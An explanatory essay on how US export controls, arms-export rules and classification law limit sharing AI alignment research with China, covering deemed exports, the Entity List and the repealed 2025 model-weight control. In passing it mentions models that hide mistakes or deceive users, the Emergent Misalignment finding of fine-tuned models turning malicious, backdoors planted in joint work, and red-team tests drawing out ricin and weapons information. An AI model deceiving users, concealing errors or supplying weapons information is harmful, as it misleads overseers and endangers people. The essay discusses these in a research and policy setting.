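# Export Controls and Secrecy Laws as Barriers to Sharing AI Alignment Research with Rival States

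## What is shared and which laws stand in the way

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers intend, and on detecting when they do not. Export controls require people to get a government's permission before giving certain goods, software or knowledge to foreigners. Secrecy laws punish people who pass on information that a government has marked as secret. Together these laws limit how much of a country's alignment research can reach a rival state, meaning one that the country treats as a strategic competitor. The main example is the United States and China, which treat each other as rivals.

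Researchers in rival states already share plenty of work. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers collaborate with each other more than researchers from any other pair of countries, on AI safety among other topics. The two governments have collaborated far less. The law also changes quickly. In June 2026, for example, the US government issued an order restricting models made by Anthropic, an American AI company.

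A well-known product of alignment research is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model toward the answers people preferred. Safety evidence is narrower, consisting of test results and arguments offered to show that one particular AI system behaves acceptably. For example, a developer might give a model 1,000 simulated office tasks, order it to stop halfway through each, and find that it obeys 998 times. The training method would help anyone who builds a similar model, while the test result is mostly informative about the model tested. A rival's engineers might still learn more from the two failures than from the 998 successes. Armed forces do a version of this work called assurance, in which a military or developer uses testing, evaluation and documentation to justify trust in a system.

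### Whether to help a rival at all

A government might want its rival's military AI to work properly for much the same reason it wants the rival's nuclear weapons not to go off by accident. If an AI system misreads a radar track during a crisis and recommends a strike, both countries suffer consequences that neither government chose. Two of the reasons Bucknall and colleagues give for past cooperation between rivals on strategic technology apply here. Some risks are too large for any country to manage alone, and some arrangements make unintended escalation less likely. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorized nuclear detonation. In November 2024 the American and Chinese heads of state agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

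The opposite worry is that making a weapon more reliable also makes it more effective. A drone that reliably does what its operators intend is safer for bystanders and more dangerous to the people they target. Bucknall and colleagues write about AI safety in general, not weapons, but they describe the same problem in civilian models, where reinforcement learning from human feedback improved both safety and performance. They add that joint work can help a rival catch up, expose secrets about other strategic technology, and let a dishonest partner plant a backdoor (a hidden way into a system) in whatever the two sides build together.

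Much of the disagreement depends on who a failure would harm. A country gains little by fixing a rival's logistics software that sends fuel to the wrong depot, but it gains a great deal if the rival's early-warning system stops raising false alarms. It is harder to tell whether anyone can share the part that prevents accidents without the part that improves the weapon. American officials could explain early versions of the nuclear lock without giving away sensitive weapon information, but it is much less clear that alignment methods can be shared so safely. Bucknall and colleagues judge that countries can cooperate more easily on shared protocols and methods for verifying claims about AI systems than on shared infrastructure or evaluations. They base this ranking on their reasoning about each area, not on a record of past exchanges. If they are right, safety evidence is among the harder things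 to share, because it comes largely from evaluations.

### Four sample items

The rules are easier to follow with concrete things to apply them to. Four imaginary items cover most of the range:

- A published method: a paper, with its code, that describes a way to detect when a model is deceiving its users. The researchers have posted both on a public website.
- An unpublished failure report: a company's internal account of how its model misbehaved, under what conditions, and what the engineers changed afterward.
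- A test model: the weights of a model that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave so that they could study it. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever holds them can run it.
- A military test record: the results of an armed force's trials of an AI system that helps to aim a weapon.

An American who wanted to share one of these with a Chinese colleague could publish it, talk about it, send a file, provide remote access, or hire the colleague. Different legal rules apply to these routes, even when they convey the same knowledge.

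A conversation can be an export, just as sending a file abroad is. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers controls on items with civilian and military uses, defines a "release" in its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. The term covers an oral or written exchange of controlled technology with a foreign person, as well as letting that person inspect equipment in a way that reveals the technology. A release inside the United States is a "deemed export", which the law treats as an export to the country where the person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. A laboratory in California that shows controlled source code to a newly hired Chinese engineer has therefore exported it to China.

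Remote access fits these definitions less well, because a researcher in Beijing who types questions into a model on an American server never receives the weights. The closest provisions concern "access information", such as passwords and decryption keys. Anyone who hands over a password knowing that this will release controlled software or technology without the required permission needs an authorization comparable to the one for transferring the software or technology itself. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) points out that a developer could also be responsible for a deemed export if its public model gave controlled biological information to foreign citizens.

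### The three legal gates

The dual-use rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), are run by BIS and cover items with both civilian and military uses. With some listed exceptions, they extend to nearly everything in the United States and to American-made items anywhere in the world. An item covered by the rules does not always need an export license. That depends on whether it appears on the Commerce Control List, which many covered items do not, and on its destination, recipient and intended use. BIS's *Penalties* gives a criminal maximum of 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation. The administrative maximum is $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026), by the law firm Baker McKenzie, explains that federal agencies are keeping the 2025 amounts through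 2026. BIS can also deny a violator its export privileges, which bars other businesses from taking part in export transactions with it. For a technology company, that might hurt more than the fine.

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), run by the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, cover weapons and the knowledge and services that go with them. A person can trigger the rules by exporting a weapon, passing on technical data or performing a defense service, and the last two matter most for research. Both terms are defined in eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. Under eCFR's *Technical data*, the term includes information needed to design, build, operate, test or modify a weapon or other military item. Under eCFR's *Defense service*, the term means helping a foreign person with any of those activities, in the United States or abroad.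 Bloomfield and colleagues call this regime the stricter of the two because it requires government authorization for virtually any export of technical data to a foreigner. The maximum civil penalty is $1,271,078 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to Baker McKenzie's *Annual Increase in Civil Monetary Penalties for OFAC, State, Commerce, and DOE*. The maximum criminal penalty is 20 years in prison and $1 million per count, according to a compliance guide, ITAR Consultant's *ITAR Violations and Penalties*.

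A government classifies information by formally marking it as secret, which limits who may receive it. Under the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials with delegated authority may classify information. The government must own or control the information or have had it produced, and the official must be able to describe how disclosure could damage national security. Eligible subjects include weapons systems and scientific matters relating to national security, but not basic research with no clear connection to national security. Under the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, a federal employee who knowingly gives classified information to a foreign government's agent without authorization faces up to ten years in prison. The espionage statutes in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Synopses Of Key National Defense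 And National Security Provisions* apply to anyone, including people outside government, who delivers national defense information to a foreign country's agents with reason to believe that it will injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

### Permission at one gate

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides an item's status under the dual-use rules, its decision has no effect on any other agency's program. BIS tells exporters that they may have to comply with more than one program.

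Bloomfield and colleagues use biosecurity testing as an example. Evaluators try to get a model to help with a biological weapon so that its developer can fix the weakness. Prompts about synthesizing the toxin ricin may fall under the dual-use rules, and methods for weaponizing anthrax may fall under the arms-export rules. One round of tests with Canadian, British and European specialists could therefore require several authorizations from two departments. Each can take a month or more, while competition pushes companies to finish testing in weeks. In a submission to the White House in October 2025, OpenAI listed export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing". OpenAI has an interest in lighter rules, but its complaint matches the lawyers' analysis.

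Those specialists all come from friendly countries. No license is needed to share certain biological technology with members of the Australia Group, a 43-member consortium that tries to stop the spread of chemical and biological weapons. China is not a member, so this exemption would not cover a Chinese evaluator.

Content can matter as much as nationality. The dual-use rules apply to information only if it counts as "technology", roughly what a person needs to develop, produce or use an item. An unpublished failure report that describes a chatbot flattering its users might fall outside the rules, while one that reproduces the model's working instructions for making ricin could need a license. Either report is very unlikely to be classified while it remains a private company's own work, because the government neither owns nor controls it. That can change when the government does the testing.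 The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2, 2026, directs agencies to set up a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The military test record faces the most obstacles, because it probably contains technical data and an official may well have classified it.

### What publication changes

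Publishing unclassified information generally removes it from both sets of export rules. Under the dual-use rules, unclassified technology or software is no longer covered once someone makes it available to the public without restrictions on further distribution, and eCFR's *Published* lists posting it on the internet as one way to do so. The published method and its code can therefore be sent to China. A separate exclusion for fundamental research covers some work that researchers intend to publish but have not yet published. Bloomfield and colleagues note that confidential test results generally qualify for neither exception, so the unpublished failure report remains subject to the rules if it contains technology.

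A company can often publish its failure report worldwide, including in China, without asking BIS. If it prefers to send the same report in confidence to one Chinese laboratory, it has to work out whether it needs a license. The law therefore makes publishing easier than sharing privately, but companies have commercial reasons not to publish. They may also have safety reasons, since a detailed account of how a model fails can help people who want to make it fail.

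The arms-export rules have a similar exception for information in the public domain, with more conditions. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* sets the two texts side by side. Information qualifies if it is sold at bookstores, available in public libraries, or presented at an open conference in the United States. A general public release, the category that best fits a post on a website, qualifies only if the responsible government department has approved it first. The clause on fundamental research covers accredited American universities, but much alignment research happens in companies. The public-domain exception belongs to the definition of technical data, but the definition of a defense service has no matching exception. An American who shows foreign engineers how to apply an alignment method to their missile may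 therefore be performing a defense service, even if the method is fully public.

Under the 2009 order, an unauthorized disclosure does not automatically declassify the same or similar information. If a contractor leaks the military test record and thousands of people download it, the record stays classified until an authorized official declassifies it. The leak does not exempt the record from the export rules either, because the dual-use exception covers only unclassified material and no department has approved the release. An American official who discusses the contents with a Chinese counterpart without authorization can still commit a crime, even if both have already read the record online.

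## United States dual-use rules: published research and foreign colleagues

An American who wants to share research with a Chinese colleague can check it against the dual-use rules (EAR) by working through five questions:

1. Is the information already public? If so, the rules do not cover it.
2. Does it come from research that the team intends to publish and is free to publish? The rules do not cover that either.
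3. If it is neither, does it count as "technology", and does it match an entry on the Commerce Control List?
4. Who will receive it, and what for? Some recipients and uses require a license even for technology that matches no entry.
5. Will the American also do work for the recipient? Some work requires a license even if everything the American explains is public.

Under BIS's *Part 736*, someone who finds no license requirement along the way may go ahead.

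### Public information

The published method is already on a public website, so the analysis can stop at the first question. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, in the version of August 13, 2026, information also counts as published when an author sends a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to a co-author, journal editor, reviewer or conference organizer, intending it to become public if it is accepted. An American can therefore email a draft paper on detecting deception to a co-author in Beijing months before anyone else reads it. The main exceptions are some encryption software and files that a machine can use directly to make a gun, and neither has much to do with alignment.

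The authors usually know more than they put in the paper. Suppose a reader in Shanghai asks why the detector works badly on larger models, and one author describes three failed experiments that the paper left out. Those experiments were not published with the paper, so the author needs another reason to think they can share the answer freely.

### Research that the team intends to publish

That reason is often the fundamental research exclusion, which BIS defines in *Part 734* (version of August 17, 2026). The work must be in science, engineering or mathematics, and its results must be of a kind that researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly. The team must also not have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. BIS said in an older answer in its *Deemed Exports FAQs* that research intended for publication qualifies even if no journal accepts it.

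The exclusion grew out of a dispute in the 1980s about how much the Soviet Union was learning from American science. According to Physics Today, the government used export control regulations and a 1981 amendment to the Atomic Energy Act to keep dozens of unclassified papers out of conferences that foreigners attended. Several professional societies protested, while a few began to censor themselves. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences study, led by Dale Corson, president emeritus of Cornell University, had concluded that a significant amount of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication had played only a minor part.

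President Ronald Reagan's administration responded on September 21, 1985, with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. Under the directive, the products of fundamental research were to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control of federally funded research at universities and laboratories, the government was to use classification, and each agency had to decide whether to classify the work before awarding a grant. The White House announced the policy six days later, citing widespread concern that efforts to keep sensitive technology from adversaries could restrain the exchange of basic science.

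The directive still let the government restrict some research. Physics Today noted that agencies could keep reviewing research in progress for possible classification, so a project could start in the open and later become secret. The directive also made an exception for restrictions under existing statutes, which include export control laws. BIS's present rule is broader in one way, because it is not limited to federally funded work or to universities and laboratories, so a private AI company's work can also qualify as fundamental research.

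Researchers can lose the exclusion by giving a sponsor too much say over publication. Suppose an AI company lets a university group study an unreleased model and asks to read the paper first. The group keeps the exclusion if the company checks only for proprietary information it supplied, or delays the paper briefly to protect patent rights. If the company can block the paper because the results are embarrassing, the group is no longer free to publish and loses the exclusion. Even when the exclusion applies, it covers only what comes out of the research, so any controlled technology the company gave the group stays under the rules.

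A project can also lose the fundamental research exclusion by restricting participation by nationality. Berkeley Lab's *Fundamental Research Exclusion*, guidance from a US national laboratory, says the exclusion applies only if the project accepts no citizenship-based restrictions on who may join the team. A professor who agrees to a sponsor's demand to keep Chinese students off an alignment project, hoping to avoid trouble with export controls, may therefore make the project subject to them. A general reminder in a government grant that export control laws exist does not have this effect.

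For company laboratories, the most important way to lose the exclusion is to decide to keep results proprietary. Any technology in the results then becomes subject to the rules, even though the results are the same. If the company later lifts the restriction, the results can qualify again.

The status of company research is less clear before the company decides whether to restrict it. Employees of AI companies often need their employer's approval to publish. BIS accepts some prepublication reviews, including those for patents, for a sponsor's proprietary information and for work by federal scientists, but it does not mention a company's review of its own research. On a strict reading, employees who need approval are not free to publish, so the exclusion never protects their unpublished work. On a looser reading, it protects the work until the company decides to restrict it. The looser reading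 fits better with BIS's note, under which research loses protection when the company makes that decision. A cautious company lawyer might still advise against relying on this reading.

### A conversation in California

Suppose an alignment researcher at a California company tells a colleague over lunch that a new training method taught their model to hide its mistakes. The colleague is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, and the result is unpublished. The remark is outside the rules if the team is doing fundamental research and plans to publish the result, but it is a deemed export to China if the company has decided to keep the result secret and the remark contains technology as the rules define it.

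A researcher needs a license for a deemed export only if the technology matches an entry that restricts exports to China, or if one of the controls on recipients and uses applies. A finding about a model that hides its mistakes will rarely meet either condition. A similar lunch conversation at a company that makes advanced chips could be much riskier.

The colleague's immigration status also matters. A Chinese citizen with permanent residence in the United States is not a foreign person under these rules, so a remark to that colleague is not an export. If the colleague is on a US visa and most recently became a permanent resident of Canada, the remark is an export to Canada.

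A company may also make a deemed export if an unreleased model gives a foreign employee controlled information in response to a prompt. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes this risk, noting that unreleased models may lack the safeguards of public versions. The risk is greater for alignment researchers than for most staff, because their work includes provoking bad behavior from models. The article recommends technology control plans, which combine records of model use, staff screening, limits on access, training and audits. Research universities and defense contractors already use such plans to employ foreigners without breaking the rules.

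### What the control list covers

Many entries on the control list cover only "required" technology, which BIS defines as the part that is peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled level of performance. BIS gives the example of a product that needs a license only if it runs at 400 megahertz or more. A manufacturer can reach 399 megahertz with techniques A, B and C, and 400 or more by adding D and E. Only D and E are required technology, even though the manufacturer needs all five techniques to make the controlled product.

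A training method that stops a chatbot from flattering its users is not peculiarly responsible for the performance of an advanced chip, a toxin or anything else likely to be on the list. The regulations still contain a control on some model weights, but BIS decided in May 2025 not to enforce it, as the law firm Reed Smith reported in *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Most proprietary alignment methods probably fall under EAR99, the BIS label for items that are subject to the rules but match no entry on the list. EAR99 technology can generally go to China without a license unless the recipient or the use is restricted.

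The unpublished failure report is harder to classify because it may contain several kinds of information. A bare description of what the model did may not be technology. An account of how the engineers changed the training probably is technology, because it would help someone develop a similar model, but it is probably EAR99. A transcript that includes the ricin instructions is the part most likely to match an entry on the list.

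The company cannot assume that the transcript only repeats public information, even if it trained the model entirely on public websites. According to Just Security, a model can combine scattered facts into guidance that no single source contains, and answering one user is not the same as publishing to everyone. The Law Reform Institute, a research organization, tested models from four leading American developers. Its testers asked direct questions without trying to get around safeguards, and every model produced information on at least one type of weapon or military item that would likely fall under the arms-export rules. The testers did not build anything to check whether the information was correct, so the result is better evidence for the legal point than for any claim about how dangerous the models were.

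The simplest solution for the failure report is to remove the transcript and keep the explanation of why the safeguard failed. If nothing else in the report matches an entry on the control list, the company can probably send it to an ordinary Chinese university without a license, even though the report is confidential.

### Recipients on the Entity List

Whether a license is needed can also depend on whether the recipient is on the Entity List, which BIS uses to impose license requirements on foreign organizations and people whose activities it considers contrary to American national security or foreign policy. Each entry specifies which items need a license and can cover every item subject to the rules, including EAR99 technology. In 2025 BIS added to the list Zhipu, a Beijing company that develops large language models, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit research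 institute.

An American company would have to check the current Entity List entry before sending either organization the failure report, even without the ricin transcript. Anyone can still send them the published method, because the list does not restrict information that the rules don't cover. The list therefore hinders one laboratory from telling another in confidence what went wrong, and publication cannot replace that kind of exchange.

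A committee with members from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, decides which organizations are on the list. It can add an organization by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, an online copy of the procedures. One department could therefore keep a Chinese laboratory on the list even if all the others wanted to reopen scientific contact with it.

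A Chinese partner's ownership may soon matter too. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule that extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organizations. It suspended the rule that November, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension through January 10, 2027. If the rule returns, an American laboratory will have to check who owns a Chinese partner as well as whether the partner itself is listed.

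Standards work is a way to share some unpublished information, even with listed organizations. Under BIS's Part 734, EAR99 technology is outside the rules when someone releases it for work on a technical standard that is public or that the participants intend to publish. This includes work on procedures for checking whether a product meets a standard. Engineers from an American company and from Zhipu could therefore discuss relevant parts of the failure report while drafting a public test for deceptive models. They could not share the ricin transcript, because the exclusion does not cover most technology on the control list.

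### Military recipients and work by Americans

BIS's *§ 744.21 Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, in its December 2024 text, requires a license for an item that the sender knows is for the Chinese military only if the item is on a separate list. For Russia, the requirement covers every item subject to the dual-use rules. A failure report that contains only EAR99 technology would therefore probably not need a license under this section if it went to a Chinese military unit, though the arms-export rules could still apply if it concerned a weapon.

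BIS can close the gap at short notice. If it sees an unacceptable risk of military use in China, it can announce that any item needs a license, or it can send a single company an "is-informed" letter saying that a specified export needs one. Anthropic received such a letter in June 2026. Besides the armed forces, the military category includes the national police and any organization whose work is intended to support military uses, so a civilian university with a weapons contract might qualify.

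A stricter rule applies to military intelligence. BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, as of February 2025, requires a license for any item subject to the rules if the sender knows that it is for Chinese military intelligence. One named recipient is the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. The company would need a license to send that bureau even the harmless parts of its failure report if they contained technology.

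Separate controls cover what "US persons" do for certain foreign recipients. Under eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, as it stood on August 13, 2026, a US person needs a license to "support" Chinese military intelligence. Support includes any contract, service or employment that the person knows may assist it. BIS added military intelligence to these controls in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021). "US person" includes anyone in the United States. The Chinese colleague at lunch in California is therefore both a foreign person who can receive a deemed export and a US person who needs a license to support Chinese military intelligence.

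Such work may be unlawful even if it uses only public information. The section on US persons excludes published information and fundamental research, but only from certain controls on chip manufacturing. An American may post a paper on deception detection where Chinese intelligence officers can read it, but would need a license to spend a week teaching those officers to use the method.

These limits on support do not cover all work for the Chinese military. *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), which BIS proposed in July 2024, would extend them to military users, military production and other intelligence agencies, but the August 2026 text of the rules does not include that change. Under the current rules, federal employees may support even military intelligence as part of their official duties in a legally authorized government program,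 so the US government could run an exchange that a company could not legally arrange by itself.

The BIS *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (May 2025) is mainly about access to chips, but it also covers services by US persons. They may need a license for work that could help train an AI model for a company headquartered in China if they know the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. BIS describes training as feeding large quantities of data into a model while optimization algorithms evaluate its outputs and improve its performance. Reinforcement learning from human feedback fits that description fairly well, so a US person who helped a Chinese company with it could not avoid the control just by calling the work safety research.

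Advising a Chinese company on how to make a homework chatbot more honest does not trigger the license requirement if the adviser has no knowledge of a prohibited use. But BIS warns that people may not "self-blind" to avoid needing a license, so an adviser who hears that the company also builds systems for military intelligence cannot simply stop asking questions. BIS has also warned that it might put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that could support such uses, even if nobody has violated the rules.

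Sharing a method is also of limited use if the other side cannot run it. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts the use of advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it wanted to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around limits on shipping chips. A Chinese company may still read an American paper about a large safety experiment, but may now find it harder to rent the computers to repeat the experiment.

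### Whether most alignment research is free to share

The claim that most alignment research is free to share holds up well for work that is published or intended for publication. It also holds up fairly well for companies' private work, most of which probably matches no entry on the control list. The clear exceptions are reports that contain weapons information, sharing with recipients on the Entity List, and work for military intelligence. These exceptions may cover a small share of alignment research but still include some of the most valuable exchanges, such as a confidential warning to a major Chinese developer about a dangerous failure.

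Critics could still argue that people avoid lawful sharing because they cannot be sure it is lawful. The liability rules give them some reason to worry. Criminal penalties apply to willful violations, according to the reference site PolicyRisk, but civil liability is strict, according to Just Security, so a company can be fined for an honest mistake. A company can ask BIS for an advisory opinion or a classification, but under Part 734 it may not rely on either one as a determination that an item is subject to the rules, which is often what an alignment researcher most wants to know.

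Some evidence suggests that people hold back more than the rules require. The clearest case is the professional societies that censored themselves in the 1980s, although they did so after the government had excluded papers, and NSDD-189 was partly a response. More recent guidance can also be stricter than the regulations. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* tells staff that the fundamental research exclusion does not cover collaborations with prohibited parties, but BIS's rule puts the results of fundamental research outside the regulations no matter who receives them. The university has some reason for caution, because a collaboration can also involve equipment, payments or services that the exclusion does not cover. Its advice is evidence that institutions leave a margin of safety, but not that anyone canceled a lawful project.

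Testing AI models for biological risks is the best current example. Bloomfield and colleagues describe companies choosing between waiting for licenses, using only American testers, and risking a violation. They also raise the case of an American tester who gets a model to describe how to modify a pathogen for use as a weapon. The controls on US persons forbid helping to design biological weapons anywhere in the world, and BIS has not confirmed that testing falls outside them. Bloomfield and colleagues think it should but worry that the uncertainty could discourage legitimate work. OpenAI called export controls a roadblock to testing and asked the government for general authorizations to cover tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

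This evidence is hard to apply to the rest of alignment research, because biological testers handle information that may be on the control list, while a team studying flattery or concealed mistakes usually does not. American and Chinese researchers also co-author many papers, which suggests that the rules have done little to stop research that people intend to publish. But the number of joint papers does not measure how many private warnings or failure reports companies decided not to send. If the rules do deter lawful sharing, they probably deter these private messages most, because a company that sends one gives up the protection of publication and has to judge the contents and the recipient for itself.

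Some of the doubt would be fairly easy to remove. BIS can already issue licenses that last several years and cover repeated transfers to named recipients, so a company would not need a new one for every report. Bloomfield and colleagues want BIS and the State Department to publish guidance on biological testing and to create exceptions for approved organizations. They suggest limiting those exceptions to specialists from countries the government considers low-risk. This would make testing with British or Canadian experts easier but would probably not help a Chinese evaluator.

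## Model weights: the 2025 control, its repeal and the free-speech question

An engineer in Beijing can test a published alignment method on their own model. But some findings are about the internals of one particular model, and nobody outside the company that developed it can check those findings properly without the model's weights.

### Findings that outsiders cannot check from a paper

Interpretability research studies how a model works internally. Suppose an American company reports that a certain pattern of internal activity appears whenever its model is about to lie. To check this, a researcher in Shanghai would want to give the model new questions, record the activity, and suppress the pattern to see whether the lying stops. Ordinary users can't record or suppress the activity, because they see only the model's text output. With the weights, the researcher could run the whole test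 on their own computers.

Test models, which researchers deliberately train to misbehave, raise the same problem. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code and found that some became malicious and deceptive in conversations unrelated to code. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) cites the experiment as an example of training's unintended effects. The misbehavior was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in a Qwen model whose weights the Chinese company Alibaba had published. Anyone can download the Qwen model, repeat the training and examine what changed inside it, but outsiders can't examine the inside of GPT-4o because OpenAI keeps its weights private.

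Companies have an obvious reason to refuse requests for weights. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, points out that a copy of the weights is in practice a copy of the model. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A company that shares weights so that a rival can check one safety claim also gives the rival all of the model's other capabilities. The company could instead run the rival's experiments itself and send back the results, but the rival would have to trust that it ran them honestly and on the right model.

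### What the 2025 rule would have controlled

In January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office, the US Bureau of Industry and Security added model weights to the Commerce Control List under a new entry, 4E091. The change was part of its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which mostly concerned advanced chips.

BIS said it controlled weights rather than other parts of a model because the basic design and supporting code are often public, or at least easier to reverse engineer than weights are to train. It also said that a thief who obtains the weights can copy them and send them anywhere in the world at once. The new entry therefore did not cover training methods. An American could have kept explaining an alignment method to a Chinese colleague but would have needed a license to send the resulting model.

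The entry covered closed weights (those the developer has not made public) from models trained with at least 10^26 operations, or single calculations, according to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. At typical efficiency, 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need roughly four months to do that many.

AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an online archive's copy of the text, contains a note that also let the threshold rise with the computation needed to match the best published model. If matching that model would have taken 5 × 10^26 operations, the entry did not cover a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26, even though that was over the basic threshold. The note did not limit the comparison to American models, so a Chinese company could have loosened the American control by publishing a better model.

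Published weights needed no license at any size. BIS described this as its general practice and cited a 2024 report by the NTIA, a telecommunications agency within the Commerce Department. The NTIA had advised the government to collect evidence about open models and compare it with set thresholds to decide when the risks justified a different approach.

The rule required a license to export closed weights over the threshold to any country, including allies. An exception covered companies headquartered in the United States or in 18 listed places, among them Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan. They could receive weights without a license if they kept them in a facility that met the security requirements and was not in China or another country under an American arms embargo. For everyone else, license applications faced a presumption of denial, according to AGORA's copy of the rule. None of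 the rule's new exceptions was for safety research, so a Chinese university that wanted the weights only to check an interpretability result would have faced the same presumption as a Chinese company that wanted to sell the model.

The rule also covered the weights of foreign models trained on advanced chips made with American technology or equipment, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. A French company that had trained a large enough model on such chips would have needed American permission to send the weights to Beijing. The entry also covered versions of these foreign models that someone had trained further or modified, which matters for alignment research because people usually make a test model by giving an existing model extra training.

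BIS was much less strict about employees. The license requirement did not apply to deemed exports to permanent, regular employees of companies headquartered in the United States or the 18 listed places. A Chinese citizen with a permanent job at such a company's California laboratory could have worked with the weights without a license. BIS said its strategy focused on where the weights were physically located, and it added no restrictions on using a model over the internet.

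### The repeal and what it left in place

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. Earlier that month, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and American allies. It promised a replacement but did not fully explain what would be in it. According to Morrison Foerster, this left people unsure which parts of the rule still applied, since some parts only codified existing BIS guidance.

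The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule 18 months later through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. In it, BIS notes that it had never enforced the earlier rule. Morrison Foerster confirms that the repeal removed entry 4E091. Copies of the regulations from before November 19 still contain the entry and could mislead anyone who relies on them. Two parts of the 2025 rule survived, neither of which concerns model weights: an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of American controls on certain foreign-made chips.

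The control list therefore no longer has an entry for model weights. Closed weights in the United States are still subject to the dual-use rules, but most are probably EAR99, the label for items that match no entry. If so, an American company could send the weights of its best model to an ordinary Chinese university without a license, even though BIS had recently wanted to control such weights worldwide.

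The controls on recipients and uses still apply. A company would need a license to send any closed weights to Zhipu, which is on the Entity List, or to Chinese military intelligence. It would also need a license if BIS had required one in an is-informed letter, like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 about two of its models.

In most cases the law hardly matters, because a company that spent $200 million on a model will not give it to a competitor whether or not it needs a license. The law matters more for a laboratory that wants to share a small model for research. The present rules give that laboratory more freedom than the 2025 rule would have if BIS had enforced it, but only if the model is large enough that the 2025 rule would have covered it.

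### Encryption code and the First Amendment

If the government controls weights again, developers may argue that the controls violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The closest precedent is a set of 1990s lawsuits over encryption software. Until late 1996, the State Department's munitions list included such software, so an American who wanted to send an encryption program abroad needed a license from the office that licensed weapons exports.

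In 1994 an engineer named Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that included the source code of several encryption programs. The department replied that the book was in the public domain and that Karn was free to export it. Karn then asked about a floppy disk containing the same code, and the department decided that the disk was a munition. It argued that someone with the disk could turn the files into working programs right away, which a reader of the book could not.

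Karn sued and lost. In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey was willing to assume that the code was speech, but held that the government was regulating it because of what the software could do, not because of the ideas it expressed. The case went back to the lower court in 1997, after President Bill Clinton moved most encryption software to the dual-use rules, and no appeals court ever ruled on Karn's free-speech claim.

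Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, had more success in court. He had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to teach it, present it at conferences and publish it online. As Mark and Scher recount, he argued that the license requirement was a "prior restraint", a government restriction on speech before anyone hears it. A federal district court agreed that the program was speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also ruled for him, two to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other. It also objected that the licensing system set no firm deadlines and gave refused applicants no way to appeal to a court.

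The judges emphasized that they were not protecting all software. Mark and Scher read the decision as leaving out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people rarely read. The decision isn't binding on any court today because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it a few months after issuing it so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government changed its rules before they did.

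The third plaintiff was Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio who wanted to put encryption programs on a website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him that a printed chapter containing the code could be exported without a license but that the electronic version might need one, much as the State Department had distinguished between Karn's book and disk. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. Because the rules had since changed, the court sent the case back without deciding whether the license requirement was lawful.

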